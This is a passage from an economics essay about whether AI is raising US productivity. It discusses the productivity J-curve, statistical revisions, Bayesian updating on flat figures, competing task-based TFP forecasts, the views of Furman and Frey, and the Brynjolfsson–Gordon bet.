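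Revisions could still change some of these conclusions. The BLS first estimated productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8 percent, cut the estimate to 0.3 percent in June (Quartz 2026), and restored it to 0.8 percent in August. Annual figures are also revised, though by less. The BLS raised TFP growth in private business for 2024 from 1.3 to 1.5 percent in December 2025, and by March 2026 its figure was 1.6 percent. A similar revision to 2025 would more than double the 0.2-point improvement over the years before the pandemic. The figures for hours worked are also uncertain. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* discusses how immigration may affect them. If statisticians miss some of the hours that migrants work, for instance, output per hour will look too high.

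### Which phase is the United States in?

The two sides of this dispute mostly disagree about how fast measured productivity has grown and how much of that growth AI caused. Settling either question would not show which phase of the J-curve the economy is in. Brynjolfsson used "harvest phase" to mean that the benefits had begun to show, but in the 2021 model the term refers to the phase when official statistics overstate productivity growth. If the economy was in that phase in 2025, true productivity growth was lower than the published figure.

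Two imaginary economies show why the published figures are not enough. In both, measured TFP growth rises from 1 percent to 2 percent.

| | Economy A | Economy B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured TFP growth | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Unmeasured investment, as a share of output | Rises from 0.5% to 1.0% | Stays at 1.0% |
| Growth missed because this investment is uncounted | +0.5 points | 0 |
| Growth wrongly credited to TFP | −0.1 points | −0.5 points |
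| True TFP growth | About 2.4% | About 1.5% |
| Phase | Investment | Harvest |

Companies in economy A have only recently begun to retrain staff and redesign work. They are doing twice as much of this as a year earlier, but have so far built little intangible capital to earn a return. Companies in economy B did the same work years ago and now benefit from a large stock of skills and processes. A forecaster who saw only the acceleration in official productivity figures could not tell the two economies apart.

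To tell them apart, a forecaster would need to know how fast unmeasured investment is growing. Under the rule in the 2021 article, official figures for 2025 understated TFP growth if this investment grew by more than about 3.5 percent, the sum of the BLS growth rates for capital and TFP. Spending on training and reorganisation for AI has probably grown much faster than that, because most firms adopted the technology recently. If so, the AI part of the economy is still in the investment phase, which pushes official growth figures below the true rate. The overall error also depends on older intangibles, such as those related to computer hardware, whose returns were already inflating measured growth by 2016.

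The evidence makes this probable but not certain, because nobody publishes a data series on how much firms invest in retraining and reorganisation. Purchases of measured capital are a poor guide when the firms that retrain their staff rent AI rather than buy the equipment. Spending on data centres could double or stop growing without a matching change in how much their customers reorganise. The executive survey found widespread adoption with almost no reported effect, which hints that much of the reorganisation has yet to happen, or that many firms will never attempt it.

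Measured productivity can rise because firms are investing less. Much of the insurer's measured gain in its second year came from staff going back to handling claims. If many companies finished or abandoned their AI training programmes in the same year, measured national productivity would rise for the same reason. The figures would look the same at first whether the training had succeeded or the companies had given up on it, because either way employees would be back at work that statisticians count.

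## Using the J-curve to forecast AI's economic effect

If official figures can look the same at first whether investment in AI is succeeding or failing, weak early statistics are poor evidence against a large later effect. In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (August 2026), Syverson argued that even if measured productivity kept growing slowly while firms adopted AI widely, that would not show that the technology was having no effect. His work with Brynjolfsson and Rock suggests that statistics can understate the growth from a new technology for well over a decade. He also thought it was too early to say with much precision where AI is on the curve.

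### How much weak statistics should change a forecast

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the rule of thumb more exact. For a forecaster who sees flat productivity figures and wants to know whether AI's eventual effect will be large or small, it is:

P(large | flat) = P(large) × P(flat | large) ÷ [P(large) × P(flat | large) + P(small) × P(flat | small)]

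P(large | flat) is the probability of a large effect given flat figures, and P(flat | large) is the probability of flat figures given a large effect. Suppose the forecaster starts with even odds. The other probabilities in this table are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if the effect is large | Probability if the effect is small | Revised probability of a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat figures after a few years | 90% | 95% | 49% |
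| Strong figures after a few years | 10% | 5% | 67% |
| Flat figures after ten years | 30% | 95% | 24% |

Flat productivity figures in the first few years barely change the forecast, because the forecaster expected them whether or not AI eventually has a large effect. After ten years, flat figures should lower the forecast much more, since most large effects should have begun to appear by then. The shorter the lag the forecaster expects, the sooner flat figures become evidence against a large effect.

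Strong early figures change the forecast more than weak ones here only because the table assumes that strong figures are rare when AI's effect is small. If the business cycle or a later revision could produce them 15 percent of the time when the effect is small and 20 percent when it is large, the revised probability is only 57 percent. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* was updated in March 2026 to say that the national data now showed signs of gains from AI, after a large upward revision. Discussing the same data, Brynjolfsson warned that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend (Fortune, 2026).

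In the 2017 conference paper's test, one decade's productivity growth barely predicted the next's, so a slow decade is weak evidence that the next will also be slow. For labour productivity, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an extra percentage point of annual growth in one decade went with only 0.09 points more in the next. Their equation gives a forecast of 2.06 percent annual growth after a decade of 1.3 percent, and 2.19 percent after a decade of 2.8 percent.

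These estimates are imprecise: the standard error on the 0.09 is 0.18, or 0.28 with a different statistical correction, so the true figure could easily be 0.4. The test is still a good reason to be cautious about simple extrapolation. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for Congress, cut its ten-year forecast of annual productivity growth from 1.8 percent in 2016 to 1.5 percent in 2017, but the equation's forecast stays close to the postwar average of about 2 percent, whatever happened in the previous decade.

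### Forecasting the size of the gain

The J-curve is a theory about the timing and measurement of a technology's gains, and it does not predict their size. A modest technology could follow the same pattern as a revolutionary one. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the uncounted returns on intangible capital should match the value of the uncounted investment in the very long run, so the error in the measured level of productivity shrinks. Brynjolfsson says in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells 2026) that AI has the potential for "massive productivity gains", but only evidence about AI itself can support that claim.

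One approach is to ask what kind of innovation AI is. A light bulb raises productivity growth only while people are replacing older lighting, whereas a general-purpose technology keeps prompting new inventions. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) found "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and a new method of invention. They took this as a sign that labour productivity will grow faster, though it doesn't indicate how much faster.

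Other economists estimate the size by adding up savings on individual tasks. The MIT Stone Center, in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, compares two influential forecasts from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both use the same formula:

TFP gain = share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks that are profitable to automate × average cost saving × labour's share of value added

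| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The formula multiplies its inputs, so moderate disagreements about each one produce a tenfold difference in the result. The largest disagreement is about how much of the economy AI can affect. If Acemoglu had used Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 60 percent for this share and kept his other inputs, his forecast would have been about 2 percent over ten years.

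In 2026 Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues used a similar formula for three scenarios up to 2030, in a paper hosted on the AI company Anthropic's website. In the modest scenario, AI affects 20 percent of tasks, firms use it in 20 percent of the cases where they could, and it cuts costs there by about a quarter. TFP then rises by 0.7 percent over six years. In the substantial scenario, it rises by 3.1 percent. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it in 60 percent of cases, and costs fall by more than half, which raises TFP by 13.4 percent. The MIT Stone Center puts the gain at 2.1 percentage points a year in the extreme scenario and 0.12 points in the modest one.

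None of the forecast's inputs comes from national productivity statistics. The J-curve can help estimate one of them, the share of possible uses that firms take up by a given date, because a long reorganisation would keep that share low for years. The J-curve also suggests that official figures may not match the forecast even if the forecast is right. In the imaginary economy A, where unmeasured investment rose from 0.5 to 1 percent of output, official figures understated growth by about 0.4 percentage points that year. An error of that size would hide more than half of the annual gain that Aghion and Bunel expect.

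### Furman and Frey

Jason Furman's forecast lies between the cautious estimates and Silicon Valley's hopes. In 冯's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?", 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Furman predicted that American labour productivity growth would rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent a year, and he rejected the idea of 10 percent. His figure looks reasonable given Syverson's history of earlier general-purpose technologies, whose booms typically added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for a decade or two.

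Furman estimated that AI had added only about half a percentage point in total since 2019, or less than 0.1 points a year, so his forecast assumes a large acceleration. He bases this partly on the J-curve. He said some companies have hired many people to work out how to use AI and have become less productive for now, while most have not yet used it on a large scale. Perhaps 10 percent have learned to use it well and gained a great deal. Furman expects the others to follow, and thinks they could even if the models stopped improving. That is plausible for companies that do similar work, but the successful 10 percent may be the ones whose work suits AI best.

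Carl Benedikt Frey expects less from AI. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he argues that it will struggle to match even the computer boom because people must spend much of the time they save on checking its output. Earlier digital tools largely avoided this bottleneck. A spreadsheet does arithmetic reliably and a search engine finds documents that already exist, but AI produces new text and code that may be wrong in convincing ways. Frey cites the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed a court motion containing invented citations that its own reviewers had missed.

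Frey cites mixed evidence from workplaces. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers by about 14 percent on average, with larger gains for beginners. In a randomised trial, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 percent longer with AI. That trial used tools from early 2025, and AI has become much better at programming since then, so the result is a weak guide to software work now. Checking AI's answers may still be slow, though, in jobs where nobody can quickly test whether they are right.

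Frey's argument is compatible with the J-curve, because building the audit trails and clear standards he says companies need for checking AI's work is itself an intangible investment. If these make checking much faster, it will hold back productivity only during the investment phase. If every important document still needs an expert's full attention, the gain will be permanently smaller. Early productivity figures would be weak in both cases, so a forecaster would learn more from measuring how checking time changes as firms gain experience.

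Frey also worries that companies will hire and train fewer junior staff, and so run short of experts who can check AI's output. In that case, productivity statistics would overstate the gains from AI. A law firm that stopped training juniors would save hours immediately, but the national accounts would not record the loss of future expertise.

### A bet on the 2020s

Brynjolfsson has made a public bet on faster productivity growth against Robert Gordon, an economist who has long doubted that new technology will bring back the high growth of the past. McAfee's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026) quotes the terms from the website Long Bets. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in American private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon pointed out that it had averaged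 only 1.1 percent in the 2010s. The stakes are $400, but Brynjolfsson called it "more of a reputational bet" in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

Brynjolfsson is ahead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated in November 2026 that nonfarm business productivity had grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019. If that estimate holds, he would win with growth of only about 1 percent a year until the end of 2029. Revisions could make the contest closer. If the growth rate so far were revised down to 2.0 percent, he would need about 1.4 percent a year. In the same November release, the BLS raised its estimate of growth in 2025 from 2.1 to 2.3 percent.

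A win for Brynjolfsson would not prove that AI caused the faster productivity growth. The bet concerns labour productivity, which also rises with capital deepening. Syverson dates the faster growth from mid-2022, when investment in AI was still small compared with the economy, and notes that Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased. According to *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021), even Gordon expected a small gain from the pandemic because it pushed firms to digitise and reorganise work. AI may have contributed later, but much of Brynjolfsson's lead comes from years when AI was unlikely to be the main cause of the growth.

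Comparing industries should give better evidence about the cause. Syverson found that sectors where more firms used AI in 2025 had tended to increase their contribution to national productivity growth by more, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail, which uses little AI, had improved a great deal. Without retail, the relationship was more than twice as strong, though Syverson warned against dropping a sector because it doesn't fit the pattern. The J-curve complicates this comparison too, because if the heaviest users of AI are also spending the most on training and reorganisation, official figures will understate their productivity growth more than that of other sectors.

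Brynjolfsson could also lose the bet even if he is right about AI, because it will be settled on official figures, which according to his theory understate growth in the investment phase.

### Can the theory be wrong?

A forecaster who never says how long the lag should last can use the J-curve to excuse any disappointment, explaining weak figures after five years, or after fifteen, by saying that firms are still investing. Failed technologies also produce weak figures. The usual comparisons, such as steam and electricity, are all with technologies that succeeded, so they may overstate the case for patience. Flat figures don't make success more likely. A forecaster who gave a technology a 10 percent chance of a large effect should lower that estimate slightly, to 9.5 percent, after seeing the flat early figures in the table above.

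Brynjolfsson and his co-authors propose that a technology counts as general-purpose only if it generates economically significant intangibles. This test rules out some candidates, since a product that firms can use without changing anything else should not have a J-curve. But passing the test does not show that the gains will come. Companies could spend heavily on reorganising around a technology that later disappoints, and investors could overvalue that spending for years. The test also protects the theory from some counterexamples, because a technology that fails it no longer counts as general-purpose.

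The model's arithmetic sets a stricter limit, because a gain stays out of the official growth figures only if unmeasured investment rises each year by at least as much. In the extreme scenario for 2030, unmeasured investment would have to rise by about 2 percent of output every year and exceed 12 percent of output after six years. Even at the peak of the software boom, with the high multiplier of 10, the estimated error was only 1.25 percentage points a year. A forecaster who expects the extreme scenario should therefore expect clear signs of it in the statistics before 2030. Aghion and Bunel's smaller gain could stay hidden for several years, but hiding all of it for a decade would require unmeasured investment to rise by nearly 7 percent of output. Acemoglu's gain of 0.07 percentage points a year is smaller than an ordinary revision, so national statistics could miss it even without a J-curve.

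Measured growth should also recover when spending on reorganisation levels off, but a brief recovery would not show whether the reorganisation had worked. If the imaginary insurer's training had been worthless, its output would have returned to $100 an hour, and only useful training could have raised it to $110. Similarly, if companies across the economy finished reorganising and productivity merely returned to its old trend, that would be strong evidence against a large effect from AI.

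### How long should the lag be?

In their 2017 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the more a technology changes the economy, the longer its full effect takes. For example, many people in the late 1990s expected online shopping to transform retail, but it made up only 0.2 percent of American retail sales in 1999 and was only approaching 10 percent nearly two decades later. It took time for shops to change how they worked and for companies to build warehouses and delivery networks. The researchers also cite evidence that most companies' attempts at such a large transformation fail, so part of the delay may be the time new firms take to replace old ones.

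AI could spread faster than electricity did, because most office workers already have the computers and internet connections they need, whereas factories had to replace their shafts and belts. Andrew McAfee, who co-founded Workhelix with Brynjolfsson and Rock, expects generative AI to spread much faster than earlier general-purpose technologies. Frey expects courts, insurers and regulators to slow it down because they change more slowly than new models are released. Both could be right about different industries. A software company can adopt a new model within days, while a hospital may need approval and new rules about who is responsible for mistakes.

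Economists also disagree about when the lag began. Rock told McAfee that the AI now affecting productivity statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to appear in them. If he is right, the two technologies have separate J-curves, and gains from the older one could coincide with heavy investment in the newer one. Productivity gains have come in waves before. American productivity growth slowed between 1924 and 1932, then averaged 2.7 percent a year from 1933 to 1940 as electricity and the internal combustion engine continued to change the economy. But starting a new J-curve for each new kind of AI would also make it easy to keep postponing any judgment of the forecasts.

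Forecasters can avoid this by choosing a starting date and an expected lag before they see the results. Someone who expects generative AI to transform most companies within five years of ChatGPT's release in late 2022 should draw much the same conclusion from flat productivity figures at the end of 2027 as the table gives for flat figures after ten years. Someone who expects a lag as long as electricity's can reasonably wait until the 2040s, but should not also forecast a boom this decade.
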